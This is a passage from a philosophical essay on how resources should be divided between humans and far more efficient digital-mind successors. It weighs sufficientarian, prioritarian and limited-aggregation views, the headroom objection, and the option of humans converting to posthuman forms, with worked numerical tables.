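| Logarithm, any k | 50% | 50 T | 5,000 T | 500 million T |

Hong finds it striking that the second row matches the 0.01 per cent in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which gives each human only T in the standing case. At a k of 100,000, the share would fall to 0.001 per cent, and each human in that case would get a tenth of T. Population growth would also reduce each person's portion of the share, so a group that receives 10 T per person would fall below sufficiency if its population grew more than tenfold and total resources did not grow.

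The rule can fail successors in the same way. With a million successors per human and a logarithm, each human in the standing case gets 5,000 T while each successor gets 0.005 T. If a successor needs 0.01 T to have enough, humans become enormously rich while every successor gets only half of what it needs.

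## How the same objections weaken the guaranteed minimum

In every case so far, humans have kept at least T. This guarantee was their only protection when weak priority would have given each human a hundredth of T, and when successors could multiply without limit. It depended on the assumption that securing enough for everyone has lexical priority over any benefit above T. The shift objection makes that assumption harder to defend. If reasons above and below T differ only in weight, a large enough benefit above T can outweigh a small one below it, and successors are the ones who could receive very large benefits.

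A vast surplus doesn't prevent this conflict. Even if successors already held 99.99 per cent of all resources, moving the rest to them would increase total welfare.

### Small shortfalls and enormous gains

Crisp and many other sufficiency theorists accept lexical priority. Knight objects that it is excessive, because it sacrifices too much for too little. Two versions of this excessiveness objection concern efficiency. (The other two concern what people deserve and who gets the benefits above the threshold.)

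Suppose again that 100 units is enough, and that either one person can have 200 and another 99, or both can have 100. Lexical priority favours the second outcome, in which one person has 100 units less so that the other can have one more. Lexical priority would also favour giving eleven people 100 each over giving ten of them 200 each and the eleventh 99. Knight points out that the verdict would be the same if the ten were billions.

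Crisp gives absolute priority only to non-trivial benefits, so he could reply that a one-unit benefit is trivial. Knight answers that a trivial benefit and a non-trivial one may be almost the same size. A tiny increase can hardly turn a benefit with almost no weight into one that outweighs everything above the threshold. Some theorists set a separate threshold for each basic capability, such as bodily health or practical reason. In Knight's view, this makes the problem more common, because a slight shortfall in any one capability would justify giving up benefits of any size.

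Successors make both versions of the objection stronger. Suppose a human at 99 needs one more unit of resources to reach 100, and a successor at 200 would get 1,000 units of welfare from it. Lexical priority gives the unit to the human. It would do so even if the successor would get a billion units of welfare, or if a trillion successors would each gain as much.

Knight suggests that sufficientarians could adopt weighted sufficientarianism instead, which gives extra but limited weight to providing enough. In a deliberately crude version, each unit of welfare below the threshold counts for 101 and each unit above it counts for 1. The outcome with people at 200 and 99 scores 20,199, and the outcome with both at 100 scores 20,200. Knight warns that weighting alone does not escape the objection, since under the crude version it is still better to take 100 units from one person to give another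 a single unit.

The same weights are much too low to protect humans living beside successors. A unit of resources is worth 101 to a human below T and 1,000 to a successor above it, so on this view the human should not get the missing unit and should give up the other 99 as well. A constant weight, like a floor on priority weights, protects humans only if k is small enough. In the standing case, taking everything humans had would make the successors only about 0.01 per cent better off, but this view would still justify it. Weights that rise steeply as a person approaches zero, like those in the power formula, would leave the human with something, though perhaps much less than T.

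### A minimum that absorbs everything

One can avoid these results by accepting the shift and keeping lexical priority. This position is consistent, but Widerquist (2010) argues in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* that such a minimum could consume all the resources that were supposed to be left over.

Widerquist relies on three factual hypotheses. First, a society can give every healthy person enough income. Second, no amount of spending will bring everyone to sufficiency, because some diseases, accidents and crimes will always push people below it. Third, more spending on health and safety will always bring some more people to sufficiency. A society that gives the minimum lexical priority must then keep spending on harder and harder cases until nobody has anything above the threshold.

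A speed limit shows how this happens. Lowering it by one mile per hour adds a trivial amount of time to each trip and prevents a few deaths or serious injuries. If lower speeds leave someone without enough money, the government can make up the difference, but it can't compensate the dead. So it must keep lowering the limit until driving is completely safe, cars have disappeared or the economic damage pushes more people below the threshold than the safer roads save. Widerquist applies the same argument to Crisp's chocolates. As long as transporting chocolate occasionally injures someone badly, anyone who would never choose chocolates over pain relief should want to abolish the chocolate industry.

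In the standing case everyone is at T on the first day, but people will fall ill on the second. Suppose that spending a tenth of the surplus on medicine and safety would still leave 1,000 humans below T, and that spending all of it would leave 500. The last nine tenths would then bring 500 people up to T, using about 180 billion T for each person. With k at 1,000, the resources used for each person could have given successors as much welfare as 180 trillion humans have at T. The human share would approach 100 per cent, even though no human would have more than enough.

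Widerquist presents the hypotheses as reasonable but offers no empirical evidence for them. The second could be false in a world with AI successors, whose medical research might make every disease curable at a modest cost. A society could also guarantee everyone a fixed amount of resources, which is how the worked examples measure T, and treat illness separately. Widerquist doubts that sufficientarians can do this. Sufficiency concerns how well people's lives go, so it would be arbitrary to give absolute priority to people who lack enough because of poverty but not to those who lack enough because of an injury.

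If the hypotheses hold, lexical priority defeats the purpose of the shift objection, because humans would still have claims above T in principle but nobody would ever meet them. People who want more than T for humans therefore have their own reason to weaken the priority. Widerquist concludes that even small benefits above the threshold must have at least minimal weight. A weight of one part in 101 was already enough for successors with a k of 1,000 to take everything humans had, though the concession seems modest when only humans are involved.

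### Protection against the very well off

In *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, Timmer (2022) replies to Knight with a view that has two thresholds. The lower one might be the level at which people can meet their basic needs, and the upper one the level at which they have more than enough for a very good life. Benefits below the lower threshold have lexical priority only over benefits above the upper one. In all other comparisons, a large enough benefit to a better-off person can outweigh a smaller benefit to a worse-off person.

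In these cases, T is 100 units of welfare and the upper threshold is 1,000. One unit of resources gives a human one unit of welfare and a successor 1,000. For simplicity, the cases use Knight's weights of 101 below T and 1 above it wherever the view requires weighing. The question in each case is whether someone should transfer resources from the human to the successor.

| Human | Successor | Weighted loss and gain | Weighing throughout | Lexical priority below T | Timmer's view |
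|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 90 | 5,000 to 15,000 | 1,010 and 10,000 | Transfer | No transfer | No transfer |
| 110 to 100 | 5,000 to 15,000 | 10 and 10,000 | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| 100 to 99.5 | 300 to 800 | 50.5 and 500 | Transfer | No transfer | Transfer |

In the first case the successor gains almost ten times as much as the human loses, even after weighting, so anyone who weighs claims throughout would make the transfer. Timmer would not, because the transfer would push the human below the lower threshold to benefit someone already above the upper one. In the second case the human has ten units to spare, and on all three views the human loses them.

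The third case shows where Timmer's protection is weaker than lexical priority. A successor at 300 needs only 0.7 units of resources to reach 1,000, so about 143 such successors could use up everything a human at T has. In the standing case, the surplus could easily raise them all first. But if new successors kept arriving after the surplus had run out, the lower threshold would no longer protect humans. If the upper threshold, a very good life for a successor, began at a million units, a much larger range of its gains could also compete with a human's basic needs.

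Timmer accepts the view's hard consequence that a minor but non-trivial benefit to one person below the lower threshold outweighs an extra year of excellent life for each of a billion people above the upper one. He defends the view by arguing that such cases seldom arise in practice. If the upper threshold were a fortune of more than 30 million dollars, for instance, only about 295,000 people would have been above it in 2020. This defence is much weaker if successors exist in the numbers discussed earlier, because a world with trillions of very well-off beings and a few struggling humans is then quite possible.

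The view is also still vulnerable to Widerquist's argument, because he expects the upper threshold to become the new maximum. With 1,000 successors per human in the standing case, bringing every successor to 1,000 units would take 0.1 per cent of all resources, and bringing every human to 1,000 would take another 0.1 per cent. Under Widerquist's hypotheses, nearly everything else would go to the few humans who were hardest to bring up to T, and no successor could go beyond 1,000 units, however few resources it needed to do so. But humans would at least get well above T, which they never could under lexical priority.

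Timmer's rule can also lead to cycles. Suppose one unit of resources would raise a human from 99 to 100, a less efficient digital mind from 300 to 500, or a successor from 5,000 to 6,000. With the weights above, the digital mind's claim beats the human's by 200 to 101, and the successor's claim beats the digital mind's by 1,000 to 200. But the human's claim has lexical priority over the successor's. Whichever of the three gets the unit, one of the others has a better claim to it. Different weights would only change the numbers needed to produce a cycle.

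Timmer (2024), in *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, extends this approach to justice between generations, giving freedom from deprivation lexical priority in some cases and only extra weight in others. Many successors might live long after the humans whose resources they could have used, and under such a rule their very high quality of life would not justify leaving humans in deprivation now.

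### Many small gains against one serious claim

Another way to protect humans is to restrict which gains we may add together. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match, but many people think we should rescue him however many viewers are watching. Scanlon and Frances Kamm defended limits on aggregation that support this judgement. Voorhoeve (2014) developed a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*

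*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) argues that we should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims. A claim is stronger the more a person would gain and the worse off that person would otherwise be, and it is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. Preventing enough cases of paraplegia can therefore take priority over saving a life, but preventing mild headaches cannot, however many there are. The paper cites an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, in which 64 per cent gave this pair of answers. The sample probably overrepresents people interested in the question, but the judgement is not confined to a few theorists.

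Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is relevant by imagining being the person who makes it, with the most self-concern and the least altruism that morality allows. The claim counts if that person could put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. For example, a person may spend their own resources on preventing their own paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but not on preventing a headache.

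This can protect a human's claim against the claims of a very large number of successors. Suppose the resources that would save a human's life could instead give each of a trillion successors one more pleasant minute, or almost two million years in total. No successor could reasonably put a minute of pleasure ahead of a stranger's life, so none of their claims counts and the human should get the resources.

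Knight doubts that such limits are right even among humans. He imagines an airport replacing a shabby terminal with a better one. Ten million passengers a year would have shorter queues and more pleasant surroundings, but a handful of construction workers would probably be seriously injured. He thinks building the terminal is permissible, and that the transmitter room example misleads people because it has a single identified victim. A defender of limits could reply that each worker faces only a small risk, whereas Voorhoeve discusses choices with certain outcomes. That reply would help humans less if successors' projects imposed small risks on billions of them, because some would almost certainly be seriously injured.

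The limits also don't stop a large number of serious claims from outweighing one human's claim. In the basic income example, 365 units could keep one human or 365 digital minds alive for a year. If they would all otherwise die and have equally strong claims, all the claims are relevant and the digital minds get the units. Timmer's thresholds don't help the human either, because everyone is below the lower one.

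### One enormous gain

The two million years could all go to a single successor instead of being divided among a trillion. If that successor could keep gaining at the same rate, its claim might be much stronger than the human's. Critics of Shulman and Bostrom distinguished between digital minds that outweigh humans individually and those that outweigh them only collectively. Limits on aggregation help against the second kind, but they can make the first kind more dangerous.

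*Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the danger with an extremely long-lived being whose vision is slightly blurry for a few minutes each morning. A doctor can either cure it or spare another patient several days of torture-level suffering. If benefits within one life add up, the being has the stronger claim once its lifespan is long enough, say a trillion years. Suppose also that any claim 100 times weaker than the strongest one is irrelevant. Then, if the being lives for 100 trillion years, the doctor should cure its blurry vision even if that means leaving infinitely many people in torment. A utilitarian would at least help the tortured patients once there were enough of them.

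The post considers a repair under which sufficiently serious claims always count, however strong the competing claim. Voorhoeve's test already seems to do something like this, because it does not use a fixed ratio. A dying human may surely put survival ahead of a stranger's two million extra years, since morality hardly ever requires people to die for someone else's gain. The human's claim would then be relevant however much the successor stood to gain.

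But a relevant claim can still be outweighed. If the successor's claim were 1,000 times as strong as one human's claim to survive, it would take the claims of more than 1,000 dying humans to outweigh it. The post criticises the repair on similar grounds, since the long-lived being still takes priority over one tortured patient. How much protection humans get depends on how quickly claims strengthen as gains increase, and Voorhoeve's conditions don't settle this.

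Nojoumian separates the two problems. In "Numbers Win", many small benefits outweigh a terrible harm to someone badly off. In "Large Benefits Win", enormous benefits to a fixed group outweigh such a harm. Prioritarians who add up weighted benefits cannot avoid "Numbers Win" without giving absolute priority to the worse off. They can avoid "Large Benefits Win" only with the upper bound discussed earlier, which the power formula has only when γ is above 1.

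Suppose γ is 2, a project would halve the welfare of a human at T, and a successor has 1,000 times that human's initial welfare. The human's loss matters at least 1,000 times as much as any benefit the successor could receive. If 2,000 such successors each doubled their welfare, their combined gain in moral value would equal the human's loss, and the gains of more successors would outweigh it. But each successor's claim would be only 1/2,000 as strong as the human's, so a relevance test might well exclude them. Bounded priority and limited aggregation together could therefore protect a human's basic needs against the claims of very well-off successors without lexical priority.

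Nojoumian argues that the bound follows from the modest-sounding judgement that a 1 per cent gain for one person cannot outweigh a 0.9 per cent loss for another at the same level. Under the power formula, though, this judgement requires γ to be about 11, which is a far stronger priority than most people would accept once they saw what it implied. A prioritarian who rejects the judgement can still get a bound by setting γ at 2.

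The kind of protection humans need depends partly on how welfare varies with the size of a mind. Shulman and Bostrom consider two possibilities. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build larger minds, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most total welfare. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would. Limited aggregation would protect humans best in the first case, provided each tiny mind had only a small benefit at stake.

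Limited aggregation only sometimes protects humans who already have enough, because Voorhoeve's conditions don't refer to the threshold. A human with 10 T who could gain ten more years of healthy life would still take priority over a trillion successors who could each gain a pleasant minute. But if a successor faced deletion, ten billion humans' claims to slightly better holidays would not count at all. Surplus resources that would give a human ten good years could give one successor ten thousand, so the human's claim may be relevant but will usually be weaker.

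Bounded priority protects people above T much more strongly, perhaps too strongly, because the bound applies at every level of welfare. If γ is 2, taking half the resources of a human with 100 T would still leave them with 50 T, but that loss would matter ten times as much as any benefit to a successor 1,000 times as well off as a human at T.

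## What an interest in room to improve can claim

The headroom objection depends on how much better people's lives could become, whereas priority and equality depend on how well off people already are. A person may have a comfortable home, good health and eighty good years, and still want to master the cello, see their great-grandchildren grow up or find out what it is like to think ten times faster. According to the objection, these wants still have moral weight when everyone has enough.

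### Three interests and a safety margin

An interest in room to improve can be an interest in more welfare, such as more pleasure, more comfort or more years of the same good life. It can also be an interest in developing abilities and carrying out long projects, like learning an instrument or restoring a forest. Or it can be an interest in having the option to become posthuman, which here means gaining capacities far beyond any that humans have now. One change can serve all three interests. Someone who lived to 300 would have more good years, more time to learn and perhaps a different kind of life. But the interests have different limits, and they put humans in competition with successors in different ways.

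Like room to improve, a safety margin consists of resources above T, but its purpose is to keep a person at T. Bostrom and Shulman give a reason why humans might want a large one. If wars and expropriations kept happening at their usual intervals, but on digital timescales, anyone with a normal human lifespan would have to survive an implausible number of them. For example, if upheavals that used to come every fifty years came a thousand times as often, there would be one about every eighteen days. A private reserve would be a poor defence, since each upheaval could destroy it too. Bostrom and Shulman instead call for extremely stable peace and economic protections. Someone who accepts the negative thesis can grant all the security a person needs to stay at T, so the headroom objection depends on an interest that remains even when T is completely secure.

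### Which interests anyone can fully satisfy

The philosopher Joseph Raz called a principle satiable if people can meet its demands completely, so that nothing could satisfy it further. For example, a passenger who has the bus fare needs no more money for the ticket. Raz thought the principle of making people happy was satiable, but the principle of maximising pleasure was not. He also believed that all the ideals at the foundation of morality were satiable.

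Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, argues that this last claim conflicts with Raz's later discussion of a lifeguard who can reach either three drowning swimmers or two others. Raz says the lifeguard has reason to save all five, and should save the three because that comes closer to saving everyone. Edward replies that if reason can demand the impossible, Raz can no longer rule out insatiable principles. This seems too quick, because the demand to save five people could be fully met with a second lifeguard's help, while a demand for ever more pleasure could not be fully met however many people helped. An interest can therefore be satiable even when there are too few resources to satisfy it.

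Raz distinguishes satiable interests, which can be fully satisfied, from insatiable ones. If the interest in further welfare is an interest in being happy, it is satiable, and many humans at T may already have satisfied it. If it is an interest in having as much pleasure as possible, no one can ever fully satisfy it.

Shields relies on satiable reasons to explain why our reasons change at the threshold, and Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, raises a difficulty that also affects room to improve. Shields holds that we have weighty reasons to secure sufficient autonomy for everyone, where autonomy means living by one's own authentic judgements. Huseby points out that these reasons could be satiable because people can become fully autonomous, or because some lower level is sufficient, in which case someone has to say what that level is. Full autonomy seems possible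 with respect to coercion, since a person can be entirely free from threats, but people can always have more options or deliberate better. Eventually the extra options become so trivial that they make no difference to how anyone lives, and Huseby accepts that autonomy is then complete for practical purposes. But by then there may be no reason to give the person more autonomy, and Shields's principle would work like the negative thesis with a very high threshold.

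The same thing happens if room to improve runs out. Suppose humans fully satisfy their interest in further welfare at 100 T. Anyone who thinks this interest gives humans a claim could raise the threshold to 100 T and keep the negative thesis above it. The claim would also be to a fixed amount, which is 1 per cent of all resources in the standing case but would be only 0.00001 per cent if the total grew to a billion times what human sufficiency now requires. If humans' room to improve never runs out, they always have some claim to more, but so do successors whose room never runs out.

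The option of becoming posthuman is easier to provide than it sounds. Huseby discusses Shields's example of a house buyer who doesn't know the risks of a purchase but has the contact details of a surveyor who could assess them. Huseby thinks this buyer is already fully autonomous for practical purposes, because they can choose to call the surveyor. Likewise, someone with a safe and affordable way to become posthuman fully has the option, even if they never use it. Their wants after becoming posthuman could be limitless, but those are a separate matter.

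### The enjoyment of growing abilities

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains the interest in developing abilities by a psychological tendency he calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things equal, people enjoy exercising their abilities, and they enjoy it more as the abilities grow or the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. Rawls imagines chains of activities, each using all the skills of the one below it and some new ones, and he thinks people tend to move up whichever chains they are on. He attributes to Aristotle the point that many pleasures come from using our faculties and not from making up a deficiency. If so, Crisp's spectator, whose compassion responds to what people lack, could overlook much of what makes a life better.

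Rawls expects people to stop improving their skills at some point. He assumes that natural talent has an upper bound while training can always become harder, so the strain of further practice eventually matches the enjoyment of greater skill. People also stop when improving further would take time and energy from something they prefer. This is why most of us tie our shoelaces in the ordinary way, although a prisoner in a cell might make such routines elaborate.

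On this account, an ordinary human's interest in development is satiable. Satisfying it may take a lot of leisure, teaching and equipment, but past some point more resources will not make anyone a better cellist. Huseby's analogy is a perfectly nourished person who takes extra vitamin D and gets a nice tan, which benefits them without improving their nutrition. A human whose abilities have reached their limit might still enjoy being richer, but their claim to more would then depend on further welfare, which successors can produce far more efficiently.

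Enhancement would remove the limits that Rawls describes. A longer life would give people more time, and a better brain would raise the limit on their talent and make learning less of a strain. So the interest in development stays satiable only if people have no claim to become posthuman. If they do have one, a person could keep improving through a series of small enhancements, each not much stranger than wearing glasses, and might never reach a point where more resources stopped helping.

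Rawls treats his principle as a fact about motivation that other motives can override, and does not infer from it that others must supply what people need to improve. He connects it, however, to self-respect, which he considers perhaps the most important of the goods that everyone has reason to want. People whose activities make no interesting use of their abilities tend to find those activities dull and may stop thinking them worthwhile. Taylor (2004) uses the principle to defend the lexical priority that Rawls gave fair equality of opportunity over some other aims. Rawls hardly defended this priority, and Taylor argues that our interest in self-realisation through work can justify it. But fair opportunity gives the same chances only to people with the same talent and ambition, so if successors are more talented than humans, the rule allows them to take most of the interesting work.

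Rawls holds that self-respect also depends on appreciation from others whom we esteem. Humans might find it hard to take pride in work that successors do much better. But people still admire chess grandmasters decades after computers began to beat them, so appreciation from other humans may be enough, and it requires few resources.

The threshold T may already include some development of a person's abilities. In *On Inequality*, Frankfurt ties what people should want to their own needs and "best potentialities". On this view, a human who lacked the resources to develop any serious ability would be below the threshold, and the headroom objection could add only a claim to development beyond it.

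### Successors have more room

Successors also have room to improve. Rawls says that people's tendency to take up more complex activities is stronger the more of their capacity is unrealised and the less onerous they find the training. If the same is true of successors, one that could add memory or run on faster hardware would have a stronger reason to develop than any human. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an account on which the best achievements reach difficult goals through plans with ever more intricate sub-plans. Digital "super-achievers" could pursue such plans without losing motivation or getting distracted. They could also maintain more friendships than humans can, and deeper and longer ones.

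Shulman and Bostrom find superhuman flourishing harder to understand if flourishing means realising one's own nature. On that view, a human who fully realised human nature might flourish as much as any successor. But such a human would have no room left to improve, so anyone who argues in this way that humans can match the successors must also give up the headroom objection.

Appealing to potential is even riskier for humans. Bostrom and Shulman cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's view that a baby's potential gives it a higher moral status than it would otherwise have. They add that the potential to become a supermind could plausibly raise a being's status even more. Potential in this sense requires more than technical possibility, since ordinary boulders would not gain it if someone invented a way to turn them into superintelligences. An AI that needs only the removal of a safety limit to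 become a supermind has more potential than one that needs far more hardware. An unenhanced human, who would need major changes to the brain or a transfer to a computer, might well have less potential than many successors.

The symmetry reply to the headroom objection is that if unused room to improve gives humans a claim, it gives successors a larger one. Anyone who rejects this reply needs a reason why humans' room to improve should count for more than successors'.

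Being worse off is one such reason, but priority weights already reflect it. An argument that relies on it is prioritarian, and mentioning room to improve adds nothing to it.

As with the person-affecting reply, the fact that humans already exist favors them only over successors who don't exist yet. A human who has to abandon a half-finished project loses something, while a merely possible successor loses nothing, but any successor will soon have projects of its own once it is created.

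Timing may favour humans slightly. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving copies of early AI systems so that they can receive benefits once strict safety measures are no longer needed. A successor that can be paused and restarted may lose little by waiting, but a human who waits too long will die. This is a reason to spend resources early on human health, especially on slowing ageing. This reason would no longer apply once humans stopped ageing, and it supports giving them resources sooner, not necessarily giving them more.

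A more promising idea is that each person has a life of their own to direct. If welfare is what matters, a successor's claim to the next unit of resources is 1,000 times as strong as a human's when k is 1,000. But if what matters is the ability to choose and carry out a plan of life, a successor that lives faster or more happily is not obviously more in charge of its life than a human. Each has one life to direct, so k no longer affects the strength of their claims. With 1,000 successors per human in the standing case, equal claims to resources would give each human about 10 T.

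That would put humans level with successors, but only until the interest in directing one's life was satisfied. Huseby recounts Shields's example of Bernadette, who has many options, makes long-term plans, notices contradictions in her own thinking and has the information she needs to choose. Shields thinks she has sufficient autonomy, so any reason to give her more depends on whether it would improve her welfare. Humans at T may well be in Bernadette's position. If they are, their claims depend on welfare again, and k matters as much as before when comparing them with successors.

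Humans could also favour their own kind. Shulman and Bostrom consider the view that a community or species may do this, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. They urge caution because people have used similar views to justify oppressing other groups. They add that digital minds who work as advisers or personal assistants may have closer ties to us than human strangers do. The same principle would also permit successors to favour successors, so an impartial judge can't use it to decide how to divide the surplus.

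### Being allowed more and being given more

The symmetry reply targets the claim that someone should give humans more resources. A weaker claim is that nobody should stop humans from improving their own lives. "Enough" can mean a limit beyond which more would be unwelcome, or a standard to be met. Frankfurt made clear that he meant a standard, so he had no objection to people having more than enough. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* likewise treats an upper limit on accumulation as a separate thesis, and asks whether sufficientarians should, or even must, accept it.

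A claim not to be capped would rule out laws that stopped humans with enough from saving, trading, enhancing themselves or living longer. It would also prevent the repeated bills and transfers that, under the aggregative version of the negative thesis, take everything a human has above T. This protection is valuable to a human who already holds 10 T, but it may be worth very little to a human at T, because humans may have no way to earn more if successors hold all the other resources and can do any job more cheaply.

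Knowledge is an important exception because successors give up almost nothing by sharing it, so a high k hardly counts against doing so. Suppose successors discover how to prevent ageing with few resources, or invent something that lets a human get ten times as much welfare from T. With steady returns, the invention would benefit humans as much as ten times the resources, but the human share would remain 0.01 per cent. Humans therefore have a much stronger claim to share in what successors learn than in what successors own.

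The symmetry reply applies fully to a claim that humans should get more of the surplus, because successors could also use those resources for their own development. The claim needs support from priority, equality or some special feature of what humans would do with the resources.

### A fantastically good life

Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum levels of benefit for humanity, the higher of which are fractions of cosmic resources. They tentatively suggest that the strongest case is for giving everybody access to "at least a fantastically good life", with options for "posthuman" development. The improvements they think possible include perfect health, extreme longevity, "superhappiness", greater intelligence and virtual experiences that nobody can have today. People who uploaded their minds to computers could also think many times faster.

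A fantastically good life is a fixed level of well-being, so the resources each person needs to reach it do not grow with the total available. Longevity might take the most resources. If eighty good years take T, living a hundred times as long would take 100 T. Providing that for all ten billion humans would take 1 per cent of resources in the standing case. At a k of 1,000, successors would still get a thousand times as much good life from those resources. Bostrom and Shulman defend a human minimum mainly as part of a compromise between different moral views, and do not argue that human interests outweigh those of successors.

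The posthuman options have a defence that doesn't require compromise. Suppose a human can convert into a being as efficient as a successor. With resources T, the human has a welfare of 1 before conversion and 1,000 after, a gain of 999. Giving the successors an extra T would add 1,000, so conversion does more good than helping them if it takes less than 0.999T. The argument works because humans keep their guaranteed T whether or not they convert.

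Even someone who cares only about total welfare should therefore spend part of the surplus on converting humans who want it, if the price is low enough. At just under T each, converting everyone would take a little less than 0.01 per cent of all resources. A prioritarian could pay more, because humans start out worse off. Under the square-root rule, with 1,000 successors per human who hold about 10 T each, conversion would be worth about 6 T. (If the same resources could create new successors instead, the highest acceptable price would drop back to about T.)

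After converting, a person can compete for the rest of the surplus on the same terms as any successor. The next table shows what happens when a single human converts, leaving out the cost of converting. It uses the earlier method for dividing resources in the standing case, with 1,000 successors per human and k at 1,000.

| Strength of priority (γ) | Stays human: resources and welfare | Converts: resources and welfare |
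|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | T, 1 | 10 T, 10,000 |
| 1 | 10 T, 10 | 10 T, 10,000 |
| 2 | about 300 T, 300 | about 10 T, 9,700 |
| Absolute priority | 5,000 T, 5,000 | 5 T, 5,000 |

With weak priority, a person who converts gets more resources and more welfare. At γ = 2, they get about 97 per cent fewer resources than they would have had otherwise, but more than thirty times the welfare. Under absolute priority, one person gains nothing by converting, because the rule already makes everyone's welfare equal. But if all humans converted, each would have about 10 T and a welfare of nearly 10,000, about twice what they would have had otherwise.

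So the human share can fall while everyone who used to be human does better. If posthumans no longer count as human, the human share would fall to zero once everyone converted. Anyone who regretted this would have to care about something besides the welfare of the people concerned, such as the survival of human ways of life.

If only some humans converted, the result would be worse for those who did not, because each convert would become another claimant who gained far more from resources than they did. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Nicholas Agar argues that humans have moral reason to oppose creating posthumans because posthumans could have stronger claims to resources. That problem would remain even if every posthuman had started life as a human.

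People also need to be able to refuse. Bostrom and Shulman worry that employers, religious authorities or relatives could pressure people into changing their motives, and that the changed person might no longer want to change back. As one safeguard, they propose letting earlier saved versions of a digital mind approve or veto later modifications after seeing the results. This could protect people who had already uploaded, but someone still deciding whether to upload would have no saved version to consult.

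### People who stay human

Once conversion is safe and affordable, people who refuse it get less from resources partly because of their own choice. To be as well off as a convert with 10 T, a person who stayed human would need 10,000 T. Giving that much to each of ten billion people would take all the resources in the standing case.

Dworkin held that people can ask for compensation for an expensive taste only if they wish they did not have it, since an unwanted craving is something like a handicap. A related test lets people demand compensation only from those they consider better off overall. Many people who stayed human would fail both tests. Someone who thinks a mortal life in a human body is better than any posthuman life does not wish to lose that life and does not consider successors better off.

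*Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* explains that another egalitarian, G. A. Cohen, instead thought people should be compensated even for expensive tastes they had chosen, provided the tastes reflected their judgements about what is valuable. His reason was that it is unreasonable to expect people not to develop such tastes. He would then be more sympathetic to someone who stayed human for religious reasons than to someone who merely disliked the thought of uploading. The paper objects that there is no morally relevant difference between these two kinds of chosen taste. If that is right, Cohen would have to support compensating both people or neither.

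One of Rawls's examples suggests how conversion would change the argument. He imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepts that counting grass is this man's good, provided that it is his nature to enjoy nothing else and there is no feasible way to alter his condition. At present, there is also no feasible way to remove the human need for food, sleep and a body. If conversion became feasible, a critic could ask why other people should give up resources to meet a need that its owner could remove.

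The best answer is still the one about identity, which people can give if they refuse because they think they would not survive. They need not have a special taste for being human. They may believe that successors have much better lives, and would gladly live like that if they could still be themselves. Such people pass both of Dworkin's tests.

Bostrom and Shulman think that emulating a person's brain on a computer can count as that person's survival, much like recovery from a coma. If they are right, people who refuse uploading because they think they would not survive it are mistaken. These people should still keep their claim as long as informed people can reasonably disagree about survival, even if it may seem odd to compensate them for a mistake. Trying it could not settle the disagreement, because an upload would remember the human's life and sincerely report having survived whether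 or not it was the same person. Refusing every small, gradual enhancement on the same grounds would be harder to justify, since people already survive large changes to their brains between infancy and old age.

An identity-based claim returns these people to the position all humans were in before conversion was possible. Their low efficiency is once again bad luck, so whatever they could claim on grounds of priority or equality still stands. It doesn't entitle them to anything more, so at γ = 1/2, for example, they would still get only T.

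People who are undecided might ask specifically for the option to convert later. Rawls counts it as a principle of rational choice that someone unsure which of several things they will want should, other things equal, keep the alternatives open. If conversion requires T, setting that amount aside for every human would take another 0.01 per cent of resources, and successors could have whatever each person left unused at death.

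## What a larger human share would cost

Setting aside enough for every human to convert would raise the human share in the standing case from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent, an increase that seems negligible. Shulman and Bostrom rely on the smallness of such shares when they compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. They estimate that C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B to a total utilitarian, and that it may be more than 90 per cent as desirable as A from an ordinary human perspective. If both estimates are right, C would give each side nearly everything it wants.

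In the utilitarian estimate, additional resources can always create additional successors, so total welfare rises in proportion to what successors have, and losing a ten-thousandth of the resources loses a ten-thousandth of the value. The human estimate is more surprising, because humans would lose less than a tenth of what they care about despite having only a ten-thousandth of what A offers them.

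### How quickly human returns must fall

Whether that is plausible depends on what humans could do with more. The table shows how good C is for humans as a percentage of how good A is for them, on four assumptions about how a person's welfare rises with resources. Total resources are again expressed as a multiple of what it takes for all humans to have enough, so C gives each human T in the first column and 100,000 T in the second. In the logarithmic case, a person with a hundredth of T has zero welfare. In the last row, human welfare has a ceiling, and a person with 10 T is halfway to it.

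| Human welfare rises with | Total 10,000 | Total a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| The square root of resources | 1% | 1% |
| The logarithm of resources | 33% | 64% |
| Resources, towards a ceiling | 9% | 99.99% |

Shulman and Bostrom base their estimate on the astronomical wealth that digital minds would make possible, but wealth alone is not enough. Human returns also have to diminish very steeply, and the world has to be rich enough for a ten-thousandth of its wealth to take people most of the way to the best life they can have. In the top two rows, C is a very bad deal for humans however rich the world becomes. Even if welfare is logarithmic, C reaches 90 per cent only if A would give each person 10^40 times the amount at which welfare is zero.

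This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the compromise with the headroom objection. If people can keep improving their lives with more resources, C denies them nearly all of that improvement. If they can't, they lose little under C but also have little use for a larger share. Posthuman options sharpen the conflict, because a person who converted would gain from resources about as steadily as a successor does, so C would be worth roughly 0.01 per cent as much to them as A.

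Ordinary people may also care about more than their own welfare. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive could think C almost perfect, while someone who hopes human descendants will fill the galaxies could think it nearly worthless.

### What a tiny fraction amounts to

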